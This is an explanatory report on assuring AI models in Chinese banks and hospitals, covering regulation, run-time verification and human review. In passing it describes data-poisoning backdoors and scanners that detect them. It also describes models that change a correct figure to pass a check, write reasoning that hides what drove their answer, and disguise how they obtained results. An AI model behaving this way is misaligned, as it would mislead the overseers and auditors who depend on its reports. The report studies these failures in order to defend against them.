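A bank that hosts a model first needs to check where the weights came from. If the developer publishes a hash, the bank can confirm that its copy is identical to the original. If the bank instead downloads a compressed version that a volunteer made, the hash won't match, and the bank has to trust the volunteer or compress the original itself. Some older file formats can also run hidden code when opened, so the bank should use a format that stores only data, or open the file first on an isolated machine.

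The software around the model needs the same care. A typical installation includes a program that runs the model, a database for document search and dozens of smaller open-source components. With an inventory of these, a hospital can check within minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects it. In April 2025, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published a guide to its graded assessment of software supply-chain security. The assessment grades how well an organisation manages these risks, so a supplier with a good grade could still ship a component with an undiscovered flaw.

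TC260-003, the forerunner of the filing standard, also had rules for equipment, including a clause on assessing the hardware supply chain that CSET considered one of the notable additions since the first draft. TC260 also told providers to separate the training environment from the inference environment, physically or by software. Without this separation, someone who breaks into a public chatbot might reach the training data or alter the next version of the model. A hospital that trains a model on patient records has the same reason to keep those records off the server that answers questions.

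### What backdoor checks can find

A matching hash shows that a bank has the developer's model, but the developer may have trained a backdoor into it without knowing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more malicious documents than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and one more useful to an attacker might take more documents.

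The manual check of training data for filing would probably miss an attack of this size. If 250 of a dataset's 100 million documents are malicious, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one.

Testing the finished model at random is no better. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

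Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the documents used to poison them and can sometimes reproduce parts of those documents. Triggers also leave unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. The paper's scanner uses these signs to reconstruct likely triggers without knowing them in advance. It needs the model's weights, so a bank can use it on an open model but not on one it reaches over the internet. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response.

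If a scan finds a trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour, the bank has strong evidence of a problem and can reproduce it. A clean scan is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because researchers mostly measure detection rates on backdoors they planted themselves, and a skilled attacker could design one to avoid the published methods. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly less secure code would also be harder to recognise than one that makes it produce gibberish.

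A bank can reduce the damage from a backdoor it hasn't found by restricting what the model can do. If a loan tool can only fill in a form, with no internet access and no permission to change other systems, a hidden instruction to send out customer files will fail.

### Draft cybersecurity rules for finance

Two sets of draft rules from July 2026 would combine many of these duties for financial firms. On 3 July the central bank and three other financial regulators proposed common rules for the whole industry. A week later the NFRA proposed more detailed rules for banks and insurers. The comment periods ended in August.

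The NFRA's draft would require a security assessment before a bank introduces new technology. Internet-facing systems, important systems and networks at MLPS level 3 or above would have to pass a security test before launch and before any major change. Moving the credit tool to different chips could reasonably count as a major change, while replacing its model might look to the bank like a routine software update. The bank would do well to treat both as major changes, because either can change the tool's answers.

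Banks would also have to keep a list of the products in their supply chain, sign service agreements with important contractors, and plan and rehearse for a loss of supply. These requirements suit a bank that buys a finished system, but a bank that downloads an open-weight model has no seller to sign an agreement with, and the developer may stop fixing the model when the next one comes out. The bank's own staff then have to follow reports of new flaws and decide when to replace the model.

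The NFRA would also want immediate reports of any supply-chain risk that could affect the industry. If hundreds of banks run their models with the same open-source program, a report from the first to find a serious flaw could give the others time to act.

The cross-industry draft includes a duty to manage the risks of moving to domestic technology. In *统一底线与协同监管* (2026), Han Kun's lawyers advise banks to assess stability, compatibility, supplier support and the ability to return to the old system in an emergency. To be able to switch back, a bank would need to keep the old model version and chips available until the new combination has passed its own tests.

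Han Kun finds that the drafts add little to existing duties on MLPS and cryptography. An existing data security rule deals more directly with the model. Since the end of 2024, it has required banks and insurers to review models and algorithms before use, including whether they are reasonable and legitimate and how they affect people's rights. Neither this review nor the drafts' security assessments set a maximum error rate. The Chinese term for a security assessment uses *anquan*, which could cover accidental errors, but a bank will probably read it in cybersecurity rules as protection against attacks.

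### Protected machines and wrong answers

A hospital could have a level 3 system with no high-risk flaws, listed chips, sound encryption and a clean backdoor scan, and its model could still recommend ten times the correct dose. None of these checks tests whether the model's answers are correct. Some protections can make answers worse. If the hospital cuts the model off from the internet and nobody regularly adds new guidelines, the model will keep recommending treatments that doctors have abandoned.

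Security specialists can argue that leaks and tampering are among the main risks in these settings, and that one incident can do more damage than many wrong answers. Under the central bank's incident rules, a leak of 500 credit or property records already falls in the third of four tiers, and the affected bank must send a first report within an hour. A loan tool that reads 100 customers' files a day could log that many in a working week. Surveys have found model servers open to anyone on the internet, which suggests that the danger is real.

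Tampering can also invalidate accuracy tests. If a hospital tests its model in January and someone alters the weights or the document collection in February, the January result no longer applies. Access controls and hash checks give the hospital reason to believe it is still using the model it tested. For this reason alone, it makes sense to secure the system before spending much on accuracy tests.

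The controls do not reduce the hospital's everyday errors, and they cannot make its systems perfectly secure. Huanqiu reported that Wu Jiangxing also warned in January 2026 that design flaws in the underlying computers and operating systems can never be completely ruled out. Wu said the same of hallucination, citing research by OpenAI. According to that research, a model can avoid a false answer by declining to give one. This helps only if the model, or something checking it, can detect when the answer is doubtful.

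## Checking a model's output while it runs

A bank can check for itself whether each of a model's answers is doubtful before anyone uses it. In December 2025 a financial technology alliance from Beijing's Zhongguancun district published a group standard for these checks, T/ZFIDA 0008-2025, which Ant Group had proposed. The drafters included ICBC's technology subsidiary, the Postal Savings Bank and the police research institute that houses the MLPS assessment centre.

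ZFIDA's standard, *Reference Framework for Trustworthy Application of Large-scale Models in Finance* (2025), assumes that better models alone won't eliminate errors. It advises developers to treat the model as a powerful but unpredictable component and build fixed procedures and checks around it, much as companies use standard procedures and checklists because people make mistakes. The standard covers how firms use models, not how developers train them.

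Tests before launch can show that a tool misreads one figure in 100, but not which figures it will misread in use. A check at run time can stop a misread figure before it reaches the loan system, but only if it detects the error.

### One request, from input to finished report

Suppose an analyst at a brokerage asks for a report on a manufacturer for a cautious client. Software first converts the text of the request to a standard format, scans any attached files for malware and looks for injection attacks. It also rejects requests outside the tool's job, so a market research assistant would refuse a question about someone's bank account.

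ZFIDA lets institutions skip this screening when a request comes from an authenticated internal system on a trusted network. Skipping it would be unwise for a tool like ICBC's, which reads documents that borrowers wrote.

An "execution engine", the software that runs the whole procedure, then interprets the analyst's request and looks for matching programmatic business logic (PBL). A PBL is a business procedure written as code and natural-language instructions, with fixed points for checking results. For this report, the code might fetch three years of accounts and calculate financial ratios, while the model follows an instruction to summarise management's explanation for a fall in profits. ZFIDA recommends dividing the model's work into pieces small enough for it to do accurately. Business, technical and compliance staff should review each PBL, and the firm should test it on real work before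 using it widely.

If no PBL fits, the engine can adapt an existing one with the model's help. This is one of the weaker points in the design, because the model could leave out a step, such as checking whether the manufacturer has pledged its factories as collateral. All the later checks could then pass because none of them covered the pledge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that write lists of acceptable answers and silently leave some out. It distinguishes applying a specification, which is a matter of judgement, from writing one, which means producing something from scratch. ZFIDA recommends that either software or an expert verify an adapted PBL. An expert is more likely to notice a missing step, since software can check only for the steps it was programmed to check.

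The engine next takes established facts, such as who owns the manufacturer, from a structured knowledge base, and finds relevant passages in a separate store of annual reports and news. It calls tools from an approved list for calculations. It then sends the model a prompt containing this material and a precise instruction. The log records every call and the version of the PBL, so an investigator can trace a wrong number to the database, a tool or the model.

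After each step that the PBL marks for checking, the engine accepts or rejects the result. After the last step, a final review checks for leaked client data, promises of returns and missing risk warnings. It can tone down "profits will rise" or add a disclaimer, and it must add the label that a national standard requires for AI-generated content. ZFIDA doesn't call for another factual check after these edits. A careful firm would add one, because a small change in wording can alter what a report recommends.

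### Six ways to check a result

ZFIDA lists six verification strategies, which a firm can combine depending on the risk. The table shows how they apply to the manufacturer, whose revenue has risen from 10 billion to 12 billion yuan.

| Strategy | Example | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Code confirms that growth of 20% matches the two revenue figures | Both figures belong to another company |
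| Inferring the input from the output | A model reads "revenue rose 20% to 12 billion", works out that it was 10 billion before, and compares this with the input | The draft gives 13 billion and 30%, which also implies 10 billion |
| Comparing several models | Two models separately read a bond's repayment date | Both misread the same smudged digit |
| Comparing key points with the source | Software lists the claims in the draft and looks for each one in the annual report | The draft leaves out a large lawsuit |
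| External tools | A valuation program recalculates the share price estimate | The growth forecast given to the program is unrealistic |
| Expert rules | The report must discuss refinancing if debts due within a year exceed cash | A risk for which nobody has written a rule |

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same verdict every time, but they mostly catch impossible values. The standard's example is a rule that flags a social security recipient whose age is outside 0 to 150. A similar rule for loans would accept both 3.85% and 3.35%, so it wouldn't catch the misread rate in ICBC's tool.

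Comparing the figure with the source should catch the error, but only if the checker goes back to the original page. If the scanning software turned the 8 into a 3 before the model saw the text, a checker that reads the same converted text will find 3.35% there and accept it. The checker should also look for the annual report's main points in the draft, because looking up the draft's claims in the report exposes false statements but not omissions.

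Expert rules can also stop a model from answering when it lacks the necessary information. *RealFin* (2026) found that models often answered financial questions that lacked a key condition, especially in Chinese, where the terminology could hide the gap. Larger models were more accurate on ordinary questions but no better at checking for missing conditions. A rule could list the fields that a credit assessment needs and halt the procedure if any is empty.

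### Retry, fallback and escalation

When a check fails, the engine stops the result from reaching later steps and usually tries again. It may include a description of the error in the new prompt. This helps if the model made a simple mistake, but it can also lead the model to satisfy the check without fixing the error. For example, if the engine reports that the growth rate doesn't match the revenue figures, the model can remove the conflict by changing the correct number.

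After a set number of failures, the engine can switch to another method, such as a simpler program or a safe default value. The firm has to choose the default carefully, because leaving a forecast out of the analyst's report is fairly safe, but entering zero for a debt that the model couldn't read would make the borrower look less indebted than it is.

If the fallback also fails, the engine pauses the task and sends it to a person, along with the inputs, the intermediate results and the reason for each failure. The person's decision goes into a tamper-proof log. A firm can also add approval points to a PBL in advance, so a person sees the result even when every check has passed. ZFIDA makes these points optional, though the NFRA has its own rules on human review.

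### Completion and correctness

ZFIDA suggests two metrics. The completion rate is the share of outputs that pass verification. The correctness rate is the share of those passing outputs that are right. The standard includes no formulas, but both metrics follow from three probabilities:

- *p*, the chance that the model's output is right
- *a*, the chance that the check accepts a right output
- *b*, the chance that the check accepts a wrong one.

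An output can pass in two ways. It can be right and accepted, with probability *pa*, or wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. Therefore:

Completion = pa + (1 − p)b

Correctness = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 figures and gets 900 right. If the check accepts 95% of the right figures and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 855 right figures and 10 wrong ones. Completion is 86.5%, and correctness is 855 out of 865, or 98.8%. The check rejects the other 135 figures, 45 of which were right.

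| | No check | Check accepts 10% of wrong outputs | Check accepts 50% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 100% | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| Correctness | 90% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Correctness over five steps | 59% | 94% | 75% |
| Completion over five steps, without retries | 100% | 48% | 61% |

The worse check has the higher completion rate because it lets more wrong outputs through. A manager who saw only that rate might choose the worse check, particularly since it also sends less work to staff.

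The quality of the check matters more in a long procedure. Over five steps, about one report in 17 contains an error with the better check, compared with one in four with the worse one. These figures assume that errors at each step are independent and that any one of them spoils the result. In practice, a bad scan could cause errors in several steps at once, and a later check might catch an earlier mistake, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

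ZFIDA claims in its introduction that such a system can ensure correct results even when the model makes mistakes. The formula implies that this is true only if the check never accepts a wrong output.

Retries mainly improve completion. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, show that if a system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, its accuracy tends towards the share of accepted answers that are right, which is the correctness rate. More attempts therefore won't raise accuracy past the limit set by the checker.

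Retries can even reduce correctness when some inputs are much harder than others. Suppose the model always misreads the 10% of files that are poor scans and always reads the rest correctly. If the checker assesses each attempt independently and accepts wrong figures 10% of the time, a wrong figure has a 27% chance of being accepted within three attempts. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises completion from 86.5% to 92.7%, but lowers the share of accepted figures that are correct from 98.8% to 97.1%. This is mostly a problem when another model does the checking, because a fixed rule always gives the same result for the same figure.

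*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports how well a model judged answers to legal questions. Measured against human ratings, the judge accepted 85% of the right answers and only 3% of the wrong ones. The answering model was right 72% of the time, so the judge accepted 62% of all answers (completion), and 98.6% of those were right (correctness). The check made a mediocre model's accepted answers quite dependable, but it held back more than a third of all answers, including many good ones. The test questions also had official answers, which an analyst writing about a company's prospects doesn't have.

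A firm can calculate completion from its logs. To estimate correctness, staff have to establish the right answer for a sample of the outputs that passed the check. If they examine 500 accepted figures and find six errors, the estimate is 98.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 97.4% and 99.6%. The firm can measure *b*, the share of wrong figures that the check accepts, by planting errors. If it alters 300 correct figures and the check accepts 30 of them, *b* is probably between 7% and 14%. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model makes, because a check that catches a missing decimal point may still miss a figure copied from the wrong row.

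### Is checking easier than producing?

ZFIDA bases its approach on a principle it calls "verification complexity collapse". For many complex problems, checking a solution is far easier than producing a correct one. A firm can therefore combine a model that is good at producing answers with easy checks and get reliable results at low cost. The idea comes from the theory of NP problems, whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

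Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses the usual example, Sudoku. Filling in the grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. The same is true of some much harder work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and all three were better at judging whether steps were correct than at producing correct steps.

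Much of the arithmetic in an investment report is even easier to check, since a calculator can do it. Code is also easy to check if programmers have written thorough tests, but tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* acknowledges that proving a program has no security flaws can require a full audit and be harder than writing the program.

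The advantage is much smaller for facts. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking improved results most in mathematics, logic and puzzles such as Sudoku, and less in factual and specialised knowledge. Checking who chairs a company's board takes the same knowledge as answering correctly in the first place. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found an advantage for checking facts, but only when the model's exposure to the facts in training was within a certain range.

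Banks can avoid much of this problem by giving the checker the source document. The model can then compare a borrower's stated interest rate with the contract instead of relying on memory. *JuryProbe* (2026) found that panels of model judges tended to miss the same corrupted claims when they had no reference text, so their agreement could reflect shared failures instead of independent confirmation. ZFIDA's knowledge base and document store are therefore among the most valuable parts of its framework.

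The principle is weakest for judgements such as whether to lend the manufacturer 50 million yuan. A checker can confirm that the credit memo quotes the accounts correctly and follows the bank's policy. But it has to weigh the same evidence as the original analyst to decide whether the loan is sound, and the bank may not find out for years which of them was right. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that where no exact check exists, using a verifier to select outputs raises their expected quality but can't guarantee that any of them is correct.

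Checking an output can be harder than producing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has many acceptable answers, a model needs to produce only one of them, whereas a checker has to tell borderline good answers from borderline bad ones. A model can write a plausible credit memo in a minute, but an experienced lender could take much longer to decide whether the memo gives enough weight to a falling property market.

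Forecasts have a similar problem. If the report predicts 15% revenue growth next year, a checker can test the calculation and the assumptions but can't check the prediction itself until the year is over.

Model judges have also done badly on legal reasoning that requires interpretation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and another model graded their answers, but its grades differed substantially from those of the official examiners. The models were much more reliable at summarising facts and spotting missing formal requirements. A bank could reasonably use a model to check that a credit file is complete while leaving the lending decision to a person.

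ZFIDA's second metric depends on what counts as "correct". *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues) observes that traditional assurance requires specifying the expected outcome in advance, which doesn't suit systems whose outputs vary. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience validating such systems for financial institutions, advises a firm to define what is correct, acceptable, incomplete and unsafe for each use before it chooses any metrics. Without such definitions, two brokerages could both report 98% correctness when one counted only wrong numbers as errors and the other also counted missing risks.

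### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing several models, which government guidelines also mention, is attractive because it needs no answer key. But it works only if the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two checkers accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

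Chance that both accept a false claim = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If each checker accepts 10% of wrong figures and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 4.2% of wrong figures. The second checker still helps, but less than the bank would expect from multiplying the two rates, which gives 1% and is correct only if the errors are independent.

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models and found that pairing models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would lower the share of errors that both checkers accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. The benefit was even less certain in the experiments, where pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and a second measurement method reversed the order. These results come from reading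 the models' internal activity, not their written answers. They suggest that a bank would usually gain more from a more accurate checker than from one made by a different company.

The evidence for using different model families is stronger when one model checks another's work. Lu and colleagues found that models too often accepted wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, and that checking across families worked better. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained little from checking their own answers. They had already done so while solving the problem, in 96% and 73% of their outputs respectively. Many Chinese firms use these two families, so a firm that asks the same model to check its answer may be repeating a check the model has already done.

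*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to measure how often they agree on a wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Newer models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

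*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered Colombian legal questions incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes:

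Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking a report's key points against its source, so the result is relevant to ZFIDA's framework. However, Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, and most figures in a loan contract are less ambiguous.

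Comparing models is a particularly poor way to check forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Newer models forecast considerably better, but their agreement could still reflect shared assumptions, for instance about the property market.

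Shared errors also limit what a backup model can do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.7-Max. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, though that is only 17 problems. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the figure was 12.7%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers will also fail on these questions. A firm can't work out this limit from the average correlation between pairs of models, so it has to run all its models on the same questions.

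*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models could identify right answers better than models trained to score each step of the reasoning. The method works when the models' wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer then gets the most votes. Wrong answers are more likely to differ when the question asks for a number than when it asks for a yes or no. Two models that independently misread a clear page will rarely give the same wrong interest rate. They are much more likely to do so if the page is misleading, for example because it shows last year's rate in larger type.

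ZFIDA doesn't explain how different the models should be or how a firm should measure their shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test that needs no answer key. The firm gives both models a pair of opposite claims, such as "the loan falls due before 2030" and "the loan falls due in 2030 or later". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whatever the true date is. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone could prove at least 11% false. Half the claims in such pairs are false by design, so a bank whose tool is usually right would see a much lower rate. The test also misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

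Language models can still be useful for checking output, especially long texts that fixed rules can't handle. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a model judge as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth" and combining it with other methods. For the manufacturer's report, a firm could have code check the numbers, one model compare the claims with the annual report, and an analyst read the conclusions. These checks are less likely to fail together than three models given the same prompt.

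### What firms have reported from use

Most of the standard's provisions use the word *yi* (宜), "should", and many others say only that a firm "may" do something. The standard sets no minimum completion or correctness rate, no limit on retries and no minimum sample for measuring errors. ZFIDA recommends that firms define acceptance criteria and test each PBL against them before wide use, but a firm could follow every recommendation and still set very lenient criteria. The standard asserts that experience supports its approach but includes no trial results.

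Ant had released the software behind a similar approach in July 2025 under the name High-Order Program. *【2025WAIC】蚂蚁密算开源高阶程序HOP框架 探索大模型可靠应用* (李, 2025) reports early uses in financial risk control, network intrusion detection and finding duplicate medical charges. It describes significant gains in reliability and speed but gives no error rates. At the launch, Chen Chun, a professor at Zhejiang University, said the best technology was 80% to 90% accurate, still well short of what medicine, industry and finance need. The model in the example above, which is right 90% of the time, is at the upper end of that range, though models have improved since then.

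KrASIA's *Ant debuts finance-focused large model as AI takes hold in banking* reports that Ant has also worked with financial institutions on more than 100 AI agent products, which Ant says have made frontline staff over 80% more efficient. It isn't clear how many of these use PBLs. The efficiency figure also doesn't measure whether the checks work, because staff can handle more cases by accepting the model's output without reading it closely.

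The standard recommends logging every check and its result, so these products should already be generating the necessary data. A bank considering one could ask for the completion and correctness rates on work like its own, the number of accepted outputs that people examined, and the share of planted errors that the checks caught. It should also ask how many cases went to staff each day, because staff need time to read them.

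## Approval and human control of high-risk uses in banks and insurers

The NFRA now requires some of that reading. On 18 June 2026 it issued 32-point Guiding Opinions on how banks and insurers should develop and use AI safely. The economist Dong Ximiao considers the document the regulator's first dedicated framework for AI in these industries (Jiang, 2026, *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance*). Filing mainly concerns services for the public, but the Opinions also apply to internal tools, including those like ICBC's that only credit staff use.

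The first principle is that whoever uses AI is responsible for it. An NFRA official quoted in 法治网's *32项指导意见规范金融领域人工智能健康发展* (2026) said the main responsibility lies with the financial institution, which both provides the service and uses the technology. If a bank lends on the wrong terms because a supplier's model misread a contract, it can't expect the regulator to pursue the supplier instead. Guiding opinions have less legal force than a departmental measure, but 新华社 reports that the NFRA and its local offices will punish violations strictly.

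### From inventory to committee approval

The board first puts a specialist committee in charge of AI. The bank then lists its AI applications and grades each one by risk. The main factors are the importance of the business, the scale of use, the effect on customers, the business's dependence on the model, and the model's complexity. The number of users alone can be a poor guide to risk, since a tool that values collateral might have only 20 users but affect thousands of loans. The NFRA lets the bank decide how many grades to use and how much weight to give each factor.

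For some generative uses, the NFRA has already decided the grade. Banks and insurers must treat these as high-risk:

- fund transactions
- asset valuation
- credit approval
- insurance underwriting and claims
- risk management
- other uses that directly concern customers' interests or directly affect whether a financial contract is concluded.

In the Chinese text, the word "generative" comes at the end of the sentence and seems to apply to the whole list. The Asian Banker's *Can China's banks turn AI governance from a board mandate* reads the list as covering AI in general. If the list covers only generative AI, a generative tool that drafts ten credit memos a day is automatically high-risk, but the bank would have to grade a conventional scoring model that decides 100,000 consumer loans a day by the usual factors. The NFRA's rule on human review of key decisions covers every kind of AI model.

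The last item is ambiguous too, because the Chinese punctuation between its two conditions could mean "and" or "or". An insurer's complaints chatbot directly concerns customers' interests but rarely affects whether they sign a contract. The insurer would be wise to treat it as high-risk, since a wrong answer could lead a customer to give up a valid claim.

A generative model also needs approval before the bank uses it. The bank must assess the model's performance, security and regulatory compliance. An external model must already have been filed. In addition to filing, the NFRA calls for a strict internal assessment of an external model's strengths, weaknesses and suitability.

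The institution's risk management committee must approve each high-risk use before launch. The NFRA doesn't specify what evidence the committee must see or what error rate it may accept, so a committee could probably approve a loan tool after seeing only a filing number and a good demonstration, without breaking any explicit rule. The committee should see error rates on the bank's own files, with wrong approvals and wrong refusals counted separately, and a plan showing that the bank has enough staff to review the output.

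The bank must also report high-risk generative uses, and any generative AI in services for the public, to the NFRA or its local office. The Opinions set no deadline or format for the report and don't require the regulator's approval, so the NFRA may not have examined a reported use.

### Monitoring, shutdown and records

Once a high-risk application is running, the bank has to monitor it and have people oversee its key stages. It must also define when to shut the application down in an emergency, when to retire the model, and which backup system or manual process will take over.

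A shutdown condition is useful only if staff can tell when the application has met it. Suppose a loan tool normally makes a serious error in 2% of files. The bank checks 200 random files a week and stops the tool if it finds ten or more errors. At the normal error rate, the bank would stop the tool in fewer than 1% of weeks, with about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the error rate tripled to 6%, the bank would have about a 77% chance of stopping the tool in the first week and a 95% chance by the end of the second. With a condition such as "stop if performance is seriously abnormal", the tool would keep running while staff argued about what counts as serious.

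The manual process needs enough staff who can still do the work. If the tool lets 10 credit officers do work that used to take 30, without it they can process only a third of each day's applications. After a three-day shutdown, the bank would have a backlog of two days' applications. The bank could plan for this by training staff from other departments, or by deciding in advance which borrowers can wait.

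The NFRA also wants records of how the bank developed, trained and changed the model. The bank must keep these logs for at least as long as "the business" lasts, which could mean the individual loan or the whole product line. Even under the shorter interpretation, a bank would have to keep the logs for a 30-year mortgage for 30 years. The NFRA bars banks from using data such as customers' names, phone numbers or card numbers to train or improve generative models, so the bank must remove any such data from the logs before using old cases to correct the model.

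### One loan application under the rules

Suppose a small manufacturer applies for a five-year loan of 3 million yuan. The bank uses an outside supplier's model to read the company's accounts and contracts and draft a credit memo recommending approval or refusal. A credit officer makes the decision. The table shows how the bank could document each stage.

| Stage | What the bank does | Evidence it leaves |
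|---|---|---|
| Grading | Lists the tool as a high-risk generative use | Inventory entry, with the reasons for the grade and a named owner |
| Model admission | Checks the supplier's filing and tests the model | Filing number, version and test results |
| Approval | Takes the tool to the risk management committee | Minutes, the evidence considered and any conditions |
| Report | Informs the NFRA or its local office | A copy of the report |
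| Application | Receives the manufacturer's documents | Original files and scans |
| Draft memo | Runs the model | Exact input, output, reasoning path and any thresholds triggered |
| Decision | Has the officer review the memo and decide | Officer's name, decision, reasons and changes to the memo |
| Life of the loan | Monitors the tool and records changes to it | Error rates, update logs and any shutdowns |

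If the manufacturer stops paying in the third year, an auditor could use these records to find out whether the model misread the accounts or the officer accepted a risk that the memo described correctly. The records are less useful if the bank wrongly refuses the loan, because the borrower goes to another bank and nobody investigates. The bank should therefore have officers review recommended refusals as carefully as approvals, and sometimes have a second officer look at refused cases.

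The officer's role depends partly on how well the bank can explain the model. If the model is not explainable enough, it may only assist in a high-risk use, and a person must make the final decision. Even if the model is explainable, the bank needs a human review point for key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a material financial effect. For these decisions, the model could perhaps decide first and a person could check afterwards.

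The bank sets its own explainability standards, so it largely determines which of these arrangements applies. It would be hard to argue that a large language model is explainable enough to approve loans by itself. The NFRA doesn't seem inclined to relax the requirement. Its deputy head, Xiao Yuanqi, said in October 2026 that financial AI must keep a human in the loop, according to 证券时报.

### How far a written reasoning path can be trusted

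The "reasoning path" that a bank must store for key decisions is easy to identify in a simple scorecard. A manufacturer might get 15 points for ten years in business and lose 10 for a late payment, and anyone can check the total. A large language model has no such list, and the closest equivalent is the reasoning it writes before its answer, which can leave out the factor that determined the answer.

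Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

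A credit file can contain similar hints. If a branch manager has written "important client, please support" on the application, the model might recommend approval because of the note but justify it only by cash flow. The bank would have a complete reasoning path on file, and an auditor reading it would have no reason to suspect that the note had influenced the recommendation.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and invented a plausible justification each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1. A bank can therefore reduce this problem considerably through its choice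 of model, but R1 did much worse in tests with hints, so a good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

However, Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A long calculation in a credit memo may therefore be quite informative. This doesn't apply to the final recommendation, because the model can produce "approve" without writing anything first. All three studies date from 2025, and developers have since released newer models, but the problem hasn't disappeared. TC260's September 2026 framework cites the industry reports, mentioned earlier, of models that disguised how they had obtained a result.

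The NFRA's requirement is still worth meeting, provided that the bank doesn't treat the model's written reasoning as proof of why it gave an answer. The Opinions don't define a reasoning path, so the bank can store better evidence alongside the written reasoning. Ordinary software can record which documents the model received, which tools it called, what the tools returned and which version of the model was running, without relying on the model to report any of this accurately.

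The bank can also test what caused a recommendation by rerunning the case with one thing changed. If the model recommends approval in 19 of 20 runs with the branch manager's note and in 8 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly matters, even if the model's explanation cites cash flow. The test only covers factors that somebody thinks to change, and it requires the version of the model used at the time. A bank with its own copy can store the weights, but if it uses the model over the internet, the supplier may have withdrawn that version years before the loan goes wrong. The contract should therefore specify how long the version will remain available.

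### Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Human review is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

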